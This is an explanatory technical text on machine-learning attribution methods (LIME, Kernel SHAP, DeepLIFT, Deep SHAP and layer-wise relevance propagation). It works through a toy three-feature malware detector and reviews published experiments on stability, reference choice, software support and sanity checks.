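Local accuracy is the SHAP property that fails. The fitted score for the file is below the actual score of 2 at every width in the table except the limit. In the limit the fitted score is right, but the constant is −2 even though the all-zero file scores 0. The attributions then add up to 4, so an analyst cannot read them as shares of the file's 2 points.

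Consistency holds in this example because each attribution is an average of the feature's marginal contributions. Symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity hold too. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) also proves additivity for the image version of LIME.

However, limiting the number of features breaks consistency. Suppose K is 2 and the kernel has its default width. If the bonus for having both packing and the start-up key were 1 point instead of 2, the key's weight would be 0.57, and LIME would report packing and the signature. With the actual bonus of 2, the key's weight is 1.15, so LIME reports the key instead of the signature. The signature's attribution changes from −1 to zero, although its effect on the score is the same.

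Kernel width can change the sign of an attribution. The sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's survey is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, LIME gives each symptom a weight of about +0.13 at its default width for two features, 1.06. A width of 0.9 gives each about −0.20, and a very narrow kernel gives −3. At the default width R² is only 0.002, so no linear model fits this neighbourhood well. The LIME software returns R² with each explanation, and users should check it before interpreting the weights.

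### How Kernel SHAP differs

In Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's squared error but replaced its kernel and its penalty. The new kernel does not weight copies by how close they are to the input. For the three-feature file, LIME's default weights are 1, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.41 for copies with zero, one, two and three features off. Kernel SHAP's weights for the same copies are infinite, 1/3, 1/3 and infinite.

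Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the complete input and to the copy with every feature turned off, so its fit must match the model's scores for both, whereas LIME's fitted line can miss them. Kernel SHAP also sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero, so it doesn't limit the number of features or shrink their coefficients, although the shap library currently selects ten features by default.

When explaining tables, LIME fills in missing values with one random replacement for each altered copy, while Kernel SHAP averages the model's output over all the background files. Kernel SHAP also explains the exact value of a numerical feature, whereas LIME's default version explains only its bin. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, two inputs in the same bins therefore get the same LIME explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently.

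### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that the models used. A greedy method, which repeatedly deleted the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees, because deleting one word often had no effect. The test did not check whether the words' weights were right.

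In a second test, simulated users chose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that predicted the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on the validation data and by at least 5 points on the test data. The simulated users distrusted any prediction that depended on an artificial feature they had seen in an explanation. Over 800 runs, the users picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method.

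In other experiments, which involved human participants, one classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0 per cent accuracy, but reached only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier did worse on the web pages because it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. This word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A second classifier, trained without many such words, reached 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages.

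Workers on Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers and chose the one they expected to work better in the real world. Each condition had 100 participants, who saw six words for each of six posts. Most chose the better classifier with either LIME or the greedy method, and more did so with LIME. In another experiment, workers marked words to delete from the worse classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. Ten people worked in the first round, and five more continued from each resulting classifier in each of the next two rounds, producing 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and the three rounds leading to each final classifier took about 11 minutes in total.

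In the best-known experiment with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group spent more time looking at the pictures without the explanations, so some of the change may not be due to LIME.

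These experiments are good evidence that LIME can reveal when a classifier relies on a crude shortcut, but they don't show that LIME's weights are accurate enough to rank features of similar importance. They also don't include a comparison with SHAP, which didn't exist yet.

### Sampling noise

The most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025), is that it can give different results each time it runs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) explained single predictions 100 times each and recorded the top three features. They used artificial data with eight features, divided into six regions that each had their own rule. The top three varied between runs, and in several regions LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions instead of those in the local rule. When they drew samples ten times closer to one of the inputs, LIME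 found the three features in its local rule. They judged the explanations by the rules behind the data, so some of the errors may have come from the random forest that LIME was explaining. For a model of criminal risk scores, LIME chose nearly the same features every time.

More samples reduce this kind of variation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights in LIME's tabular version converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. For the three-feature detector, 5,000 samples are plenty because packing's attribution of 2.15 would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

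A detector with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 is much harder to explain, because LIME must estimate 2,569 numbers from 5,000 samples before it selects ten features. Suppose each feature has four bins and the linear model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The weight of a feature that the detector doesn't use would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Among 2,568 of these features, the largest weight would typically be around 0.17 by chance. Since LIME keeps the largest weights, its list could include features that the detector doesn't use, and different ones in each run.

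Recent comparisons mostly find LIME less stable than SHAP. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets, using the same number of samples for each method. They counted how many of the top-ranked features had attributions that stayed clearly apart across runs. For a random forest, SHAP did better than LIME on every input in two datasets, while LIME matched or beat SHAP on 36 and 16 per cent of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical values in every run, probably because the sample covered all or nearly all of the possible feature coalitions. SHAP would lose that advantage with thousands of features.

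LIME's explanations are more consistent in some settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. The average agreement was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found LIME very consistent when explaining detected faults in energy systems, but less so when explaining a neural network's predictions of energy use for buildings near the boundary between two types.

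LIME's stability also depends on the classifier. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured it on several datasets for a neural network and XGBoost. The stability scores for the two classifiers correlated at only about 0.43, so a dataset on which LIME was stable with one was not reliably stable with the other. LIME's stability is therefore best measured on the classifier being explained. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures stability as the average rank correlation between every pair of repeated runs.

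### Settings that more samples cannot fix

LIME's attributions can depend on arbitrary settings even when repeated runs agree perfectly. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two features matter equally. The attributions were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a kernel width of 1, but the second feature's attribution vanished when the width was 0.53.

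That version measured distance between the features' actual values. Their later paper shows that with the default kernel, which counts changed bins, width does not affect the attributions of a linear model, but the number of bins does. In one test with ten features, changing from four bins to five moved every attribution close to zero, because the input then lay in the middle bin and the values in the bins above and below it cancelled out. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, changing the width did reverse the sign of an attribution. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, neighbourhoods of different sizes can likewise give opposite explanations.

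The default kernel width makes LIME less local than its name suggests. With four bins, a typical altered copy has three-quarters of its features off and a weight of about 0.51, regardless of the number of features. With 2,568 features, nearly all copies have almost exactly this weight, so the weighting has little effect. The explanation then describes how the detector responds to random files from across the training range.

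Garreau and von Luxburg state that all attributions go to zero as the kernel width shrinks, but in the worked example, which has no ridge penalty, they approach (3, 2, −1). With the default penalty and 5,000 samples, a width of 0.25 would give the detector's file attributions of roughly (0.5, 0.3, −0.2), because the neighbours' weights are too small to outweigh the penalty. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that for real models there is usually no known correct answer to use in choosing a width.

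### Proposed repairs

Some changes to LIME improve its sampling. *Green LIME* replaces random samples with a set chosen using the statistical theory of experimental design, so that each query to the model is more informative. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes G-LIME, which draws samples from a distribution around the input. This makes the explanation more local, since distant copies no longer dominate the sample. *Improving KernelSHAP* suggests that LIME could also adopt automatic stopping rules and uncertainty estimates like those for Kernel SHAP.

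Some variants of LIME choose the kernel width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, lists OptiLIME, which chooses a width that balances stability against fidelity to the model. A wide kernel uses more of the sample and so gives steadier weights, while a narrow one follows the model more closely. The width that best balances the two may not suit the analyst's question.

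A third approach replaces LIME's linear model with a non-linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its version, HF-LIME, reproduced the outputs of three kinds of classifier significantly more accurately than LIME did. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trainable decision trees instead of the linear model. These models can represent an interaction such as the one between packing and the start-up key, which a linear model has to split into two weights. However, the explanation is harder to read and is no longer just one weight per feature.

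Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. A more useful check is to run LIME with several seeds and at half and double the chosen width, and to report only the features whose sign and approximate rank stay the same. For the file (1,1,1), all three signs and the relative order of packing and the key are the same at every width, but for the sickness score the signs change with the width.

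### Where LIME is useful

A LIME explanation is short by design, since an analyst may have time to read ten features but not 2,568. LIME also needs much less computation than Kernel SHAP for a model that one can only query. With the default settings, explaining a file takes 5,000 predictions, compared with about 718,000 for Kernel SHAP with 100 background files and all the features of EMBER2024. Most of the difference comes from using one random replacement per copy instead of 100. For a detector made of trees, TreeSHAP usually needs even less computation than LIME. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that LIME has to draw samples and fit a new model for every prediction it explains, which takes more computation than the versions of SHAP built for specific types of model.

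LIME with a narrow kernel is also suited to estimating the effect of small changes to a particular file, such as how far its score would fall without the start-up key. The Shapley value does not measure this. For single features, an analyst can get the same answer without LIME by removing each one in turn, which takes one prediction per feature. A somewhat wider kernel is more useful when several features might change together, as when an attacker repackages a program, provided R² is high enough to show that a linear model fits those changes.

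## Explaining a network with DeepLIFT

Removing one feature at a time gives no credit to features that can substitute for each other. Gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each input, have the same problem. Suppose a detector scores a file 1 if it is packed, writes a start-up key, or both, and 0 otherwise. For a file with both features, the gradient is zero for each, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

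Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and illustrate it with a network of the same form, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Gradients can also jump. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input x reaches 10. Just above that point, multiplying the gradient by the input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is barely above zero. DeepLIFT avoids both problems by measuring changes from a reference input instead of using gradients.

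### Multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, on the input and on the reference input. If a neuron's activation is t in the first run and t⁰ in the second, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the neurons x₁, …, xₙ that feed into t, so that their contributions C satisfy

Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt.

This property, called summation-to-delta, is the efficiency axiom applied to each neuron. The multiplier m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt)/Δx is the contribution per unit of change in x. It resembles a derivative, but for a change of any size. If the neurons yⱼ lie between the inputs xᵢ and the output z, their multipliers combine by a chain rule:

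m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) · m(Δyⱼ, Δz).

One backward pass therefore gives the multiplier of every input feature, and multiplying it by Δxᵢ gives the feature's attribution.

The multiplier depends on the kind of step. For a weighted sum y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the Linear rule sets the multiplier of xᵢ to wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and gets no credit. For a function of one input y = f(x), such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, software uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

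In the saturated detector, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. Each feature enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the ReLU enters the score with weight −1, so each feature gets (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's gradient replaced by Δy/Δx. Libraries can therefore implement DeepLIFT by modifying the gradient code already used to train neural networks.

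### The three-feature detector

For the file (1,1,1) and the all-zero reference, the input of the hidden unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2. Its output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The unit has weight 2 in the score, so packing and the start-up key each get 2 · 1/2 = 1 through it. Packing gets another 1 from its direct effect, and the signature gets −1. The attributions are (2, 1, −1), the same as the Shapley values. Multiplying gradients by inputs would give (3, 2, −1), which adds up to 4, although the score changes by only 2.

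The agreement with the Shapley value depends on the weights. Suppose the hidden unit were ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) instead. It would still output 1 if both features were present and 0 otherwise, so all eight files would keep their scores. Kernel SHAP and LIME use only the scores, so their attributions would stay the same. But packing would contribute two-thirds of the increase in the hidden unit's input (2 out of 3), so DeepLIFT would give it two-thirds of the 2-point bonus, and the attributions would become (2.33, 0.67, −1). DeepLIFT can therefore give different attributions for two detectors that score every possible file identically, because training produced different weights.

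### Inputs that cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues show a larger failure of the Rescale rule with a network that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, the ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier is 1. Under the rule, the first input contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the second contributes 3, the entire output. But neither input alone can raise the output above zero, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

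The RevealCancel rule addresses this by splitting the change in a neuron's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. It averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they can arrive:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the example, Δx⁺ is 5 and Δx⁻ is −3, so Δy⁺ = ½ · 5 + ½ · 2 = 3.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−3) = −1.5. The first input gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the second gets 1.5, which match their Shapley values.

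RevealCancel doesn't help with ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), because both features increase the unit's input. The rule groups them in the same positive part and still divides that part's credit in proportion to their weights.

RevealCancel can also assign importance to noise. If a neuron stays inactive because its input is too weak, Rescale assigns no importance to that input, but RevealCancel can still do so if the positive part alone would have activated the neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues encountered this problem in a test on simulated DNA, where a network had to detect whether a sequence contained two short patterns together. Rescale occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, and keeping Rescale in the earlier convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, reduced the noise.

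### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee adapted DeepLIFT into Deep SHAP, which estimates SHAP values for a whole network. Deep SHAP breaks the network into components with Shapley values that are easy to calculate, such as linear layers, single-input activations and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). For each input to a component, it calculates a multiplier by dividing the input's Shapley value within that component by the difference between the input and its average. It then combines the multipliers using the chain rule.

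The original equations use the average input as the only reference, a choice that *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) also describes. This can give the wrong base value. In the earlier background data, where packing and the start-up key always occur together, the average file is (½, ½, ½), which scores 0, but the average of the files' scores is 1. DeepLIFT with this reference gives (1.5, 1, −0.5), which sums to 2 instead of the 1 point that SHAP divides.

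Current software instead runs DeepLIFT against each background file and averages the results. For this detector, the average is (1.0, 0.5, −0.5), which matches the interventional SHAP values. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background samples, as it does for TreeSHAP. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) gives a theoretical justification for using a background distribution and extends the method to chains of different model types.

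Using more background files does not remove the error from combining components. In the unit ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), the Shapley values of the weighted sum are 2 and 1, and the Shapley value of the ReLU's single input is 1. Each is exact, but the chain rule combines them into 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each. The error arises because the ReLU's Shapley value is calculated by adding the whole sum at once, whereas the Shapley values of the full unit are calculated by adding the two features separately. The combined values are exact if the network is linear, one of the assumptions Lundberg and Lee state.

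"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", which introduced Deep SHAP, did not report how far the method's results were from exact Shapley values. An analyst can check the results for a few files against permutation sampling, using the same background data and model output. Deep SHAP's advantage is speed. With 100 background files, it takes 100 paired runs of the network and their backward passes, however many features there are, while Kernel SHAP needs more predictions as the number of features grows.

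### Turning an 8 into a 3

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they calculated each pixel's attribution for both digits and subtracted its attribution for 3 from its attribution for 8. They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that most favoured 8 over 3. They measured success by how far the log-odds moved from the original digit to the target, over 1,000 images.

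DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, but it did worse when some layers used Rescale. Integrated Gradients, which also deals with saturation, did about as well as multiplying gradients by inputs, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. DeepLIFT's advantage in this test therefore probably came from its handling of inputs that cancel each other out.

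Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 test on 20 random images with the same network. They compared two versions of DeepLIFT with Kernel SHAP and a version of LIME that treated every pixel as a separate part. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples. They concluded that closer estimates of SHAP values changed the log-odds more. The sample of images was small, and Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's output, while DeepLIFT explained the layer before it. The test also suited DeepLIFT's reference value of zero, because erasing a pixel set it to zero.

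For networks with several output classes, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a malware detector has separate benign and malicious scores, subtracting a feature's contribution to the benign score from its contribution to the malicious score gives its contribution to the log-odds of the malicious class.

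### Choosing a reference for files and traffic

All zeros is the default reference in Captum's *DeepLift*, part of Meta's library for explaining networks built in PyTorch. It is easy to interpret when every feature is yes/no and 0 means "absent". Other references give the file (1,1,1) different attributions:

| Reference | Its score | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
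| (0,0,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,1,0), start-up key only | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,0,1), packed and signed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,0,1), signed only | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows match the Shapley values for their reference, so the differences come entirely from the choice of reference. Tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, a guide to software for DNA models, notes that a feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets zero by definition. An all-zero reference therefore gives no credit for a suspicious absence, such as a missing signature, whereas a reference with a signature would give it +1.

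As with SHAP's background data, benign files are the natural references for showing why a file looks worse than ordinary software. Ideally, the analyst averages over many benign files of the same type as the one being explained. For DNA, the tutorial similarly recommends plausible references that are not predicted to have the activity of interest. It also recommends adding references until the attributions stabilise, but acknowledges that there is no clear way to tell which reference is best.

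The meaning of zero for numerical features depends on how the developers scaled the data. If they subtracted each feature's average, zero stands for a typical value. If they rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, it stands for the smallest value in the training data.

An all-zero record may be impossible in network traffic. Intrusion detectors often encode the protocol as one column per option, with exactly one column set to 1, so a record of zeros has no protocol. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list further rules, such as that the largest packet length cannot be below the average and that TCP-only flags must be zero for other traffic. They replace the zero reference with the training record whose score is closest to the decision threshold. DeepLIFT then explains why the record being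 explained falls on one side of the threshold rather than at the borderline.

The evidence that this reference is better is weak. Averaged over four datasets, the correlation used to measure how well DeepLIFT's attributions matched the network's behaviour rose only from 0.51 to 0.54, and the paper gives no uncertainty estimates. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Integrated Gradients, which used the same new reference and a different path between the two records. The test replaced features with their averages, which can itself break the traffic rules.

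A single borderline record can also be an arbitrary reference. The first three references in the table all score exactly 0, the invented detector's threshold, but they give different explanations. For Deep SHAP, El-Mahmoud and colleagues instead use a set of benign records, which is a better reference for explaining an alert. Choosing benign records with the same protocol as the alert would also avoid attributing part of the score to an irrelevant difference, such as TCP versus UDP. If the protocols differ, the analyst should add the attributions of all the protocol columns, because one column switches on and another switches off.

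### Operations that the software does not support

Captum implements only the Rescale rule for activations, while the R package innsight offers both Rescale and RevealCancel (Koenen and Wright, 2023, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*). Koenen and Wright warn that max pooling can cause problems because the largest value may be in different places for the input and the reference. innsight can treat the max pooling layer as average pooling during the backward pass.

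Captum has DeepLIFT rules for common activations such as ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU, and for max pooling, softmax, multiplication, division and matrix multiplication. For other operations, including the SiLU activation and layer normalisation, it uses the ordinary gradient without warning the user. It also cannot access the activations inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers (RNN, LSTM and GRU), which some intrusion detectors use to process sequences of traffic, so developers have to rebuild these layers from supported parts. Using the same activation module twice in a network can cause an error, so each use needs its own copy. PyHealth, a library for medical models, has rules only for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and uses the ordinary gradient for everything else.

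The convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in scores, can reveal an unsupported operation. If software used the ordinary gradient for the invented detector's hidden unit, the attributions would be (3, 2, −1) and the delta would be 2. According to tangermeme's tutorial, deltas are normally around a millionth or less on a CPU and up to about one ten-thousandth on a GPU. In the tutorial, disabling the ReLU rule in a DNA model raised them to between 1.8 and 12.1. Captum returns the delta only if the user asks for it.

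A delta of zero does not show that the credit is divided sensibly. For the minimum of 5 and 3, Captum gives the inputs 0 and 3 if the developer built the minimum from a ReLU, but 1.5 and 1.5 if they used PyTorch's own minimum function. Both pairs add up to 3, so the delta is zero in both cases.

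## Explaining a network with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes credit backward through a network, but the user does not choose a reference input. LRP starts with the score, which is 2 for the detector's file, and divides it among the neurons and features that feed directly into the score. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and continues until all the credit has reached the features. In LRP, this credit is called relevance, and a rule determines how each neuron divides it. Different rules can give very different attributions for the same file.

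### Conservation

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a conservation law instead of a single formula. The relevances R in every layer must add up to the classifier's score:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (one layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (the layer below) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ (the input features).

This is the efficiency axiom with a base value of zero, applied to every layer. Many rules satisfy it, and Bach and colleagues warn that some make no sense. One such rule divides relevance in proportion to each contribution's absolute size. The detector's score of 2 is the sum of 2 from the hidden neuron, 1 from packing and −1 from the signature, so they would get a half, a quarter and a quarter of the relevance. The file's attributions would be (1, 0.5, 0.5). They add up to 2, as conservation requires, but the signature gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the score.

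### The main rules

Let aᵢ be the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight in neuron j, and bⱼ the bias of neuron j. The input to neuron j is then zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. A superscript plus means that negative numbers become zero. Each rule gives neuron i a share of the relevance of every neuron j that it feeds into, and Rᵢ is the sum of these amounts:

| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that goes to neuron i |
|---|---|
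| Basic | aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| Epsilon | aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) |
| Gamma | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) |
| z-plus | aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ |

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. It fails if the sum of those contributions, zⱼ, is zero, so the epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the magnitude of this denominator. A larger ε absorbs some of the relevance, mostly from neurons whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel out.

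The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a version of LRP for image models, sets γ to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues explain that attributions are noisy from pixel to pixel when γ is zero, and that raising γ reduces the noise but favours positive evidence. The z-plus rule, which is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows, ignores negative contributions. The related αβ rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the z-plus rule.

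The rules give the file (1,1,1) these attributions:

| Rule, used in both layers | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Basic, bias left out of the denominator | 2 | 1 | −1 | none |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.42 | −0.89 | −1.42 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.91 | −0.73 | none |
| z-plus | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | none |
| αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | 4 | 2.67 | −2 | −2.67 |

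Every row adds up to 2 except the epsilon row, where ε absorbs the missing 0.58. Under z-plus, the signature gets no relevance because its weight is negative. That may be acceptable for showing where a cat is in an image, but a security analyst needs to see the evidence that a file is harmless.

Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. The noise that γ suppresses is mainly a problem in convolutional layers. The last, fully connected layers combine evidence for and against each class, so the sign of each contribution matters more there. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a typical mixture for tissue images, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras,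 Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well throughout language models. There is also little reason to use any other rule for a malware detector that takes a table of features and has only fully connected layers.

### What happens to the bias

The first two rows of the table differ only in whether the denominator includes the hidden neuron's bias. The neuron's input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and its relevance is 2. With the bias included, the denominator is 1, so packing and the start-up key each get 1/1 of the relevance, or 2, and the bias gets −2. Without it, the denominator is 2, so each feature gets 1. In both cases, packing gets another 1 from its direct effect on the score.

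Bach and colleagues left the bias out of the basic formula in 2015, but Arras and colleagues include it. If the bias is included, the features' attributions generally add up to the score only when every bias is zero. For the detector's file, they add up to 4, twice the score. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to test LRP software.

The attributions with the bias included, (3, 2, −1), equal the gradient multiplied by the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that this is true of the epsilon rule for any network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs, if ε is negligible. LRP is equivalent to backpropagation with each activation function's gradient replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. The gradient and this ratio are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one.

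The attributions (3, 2, −1) also match the drops in score from removing one feature at a time, but this is a coincidence. Removing packing or the key lowers the hidden neuron's input from 1 to exactly 0, the point where the ReLU switches off, so the gradient predicts the change correctly. If the bonus were written as 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), all eight files would keep their scores, so removing features would have the same effects, but the basic rule would give (5, 4, −1), with −6 for the bias.

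Leaving out the bias gives (2, 1, −1) for both versions of the detector. These are also the Shapley values from the all-zero reference. The attributions still depend on the weights, though. If the hidden neuron were ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), the rule would give (2.33, 0.67, −1), the same as DeepLIFT. An analyst who reports LRP attributions therefore needs to state which rule the software uses and how it treats biases.

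### When LRP equals DeepLIFT

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016) described LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero. They concluded that LRP, like DeepLIFT, approximates Shapley values. Whether their description of LRP is right depends on how biases are treated.

In the invented detector, the all-zero reference input gives the hidden neuron an input of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so every activation is zero. DeepLIFT's attributions, (2, 1, −1), match LRP's only if the bias is left out, because both methods then divide by 2, the change in the hidden neuron's input. The equivalence therefore holds for Bach and colleagues' original formula whenever the reference activations are zero.

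With the bias in the denominator, the equivalence holds for a narrower class of networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the epsilon rule equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero for an input of zero. ReLU and tanh meet this condition on activation functions, but the sigmoid doesn't, because it outputs 0.5 for an input of zero. When the sigmoid's input is near zero, its output divided by its input can become extremely large, and in the paper's tests on handwritten digits the relevance was then concentrated on a few pixels.

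Real networks usually have biases, so their reference activations are rarely all zero. Suppose the invented detector added a constant 1 to every score. DeepLIFT's attributions would stay at (2, 1, −1), because the constant raises the file's score and the reference's score equally. LRP without biases would divide 3 points instead of 2, giving (3, 1.5, −1.5). The features would seem more important although their effects had not changed. Fixing the reference activations at zero by hand would make DeepLIFT give the same result as LRP, but the network would not produce those activations for any reference input.

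The gamma, z-plus and αβ rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, so the equivalence does not extend to them.

### Randomising the later layers

An explanation of a network's prediction should change if the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer back to the input, and comparing the attributions before and after. *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)*, a textbook, treats passing this test as a minimum requirement for any method. It notes that guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, produced similar pictures even after all the weights had changed.

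Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in several versions of LRP. They explained the predictions of two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 photographs and measured how similar the attributions were before and after layers were randomized, on a scale where 1 means identical. For z-plus, the similarity stayed close to 1 even when some of the convolutional layers were random. They also compared explanations of different classes without changing the network, and the attributions for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost the same.

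This happens because z-plus passes on only positive shares, so each layer averages the relevance it receives. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first output, the next layer has 0.6 and 0.4, and if it starts at the second, 0.4 and 0.6. After five layers, the two neurons have about 0.5002 and 0.4998 in the first case and the reverse in the second, so the attributions hardly depend on which output they explain. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, products of such non-negative layers converge in this way.

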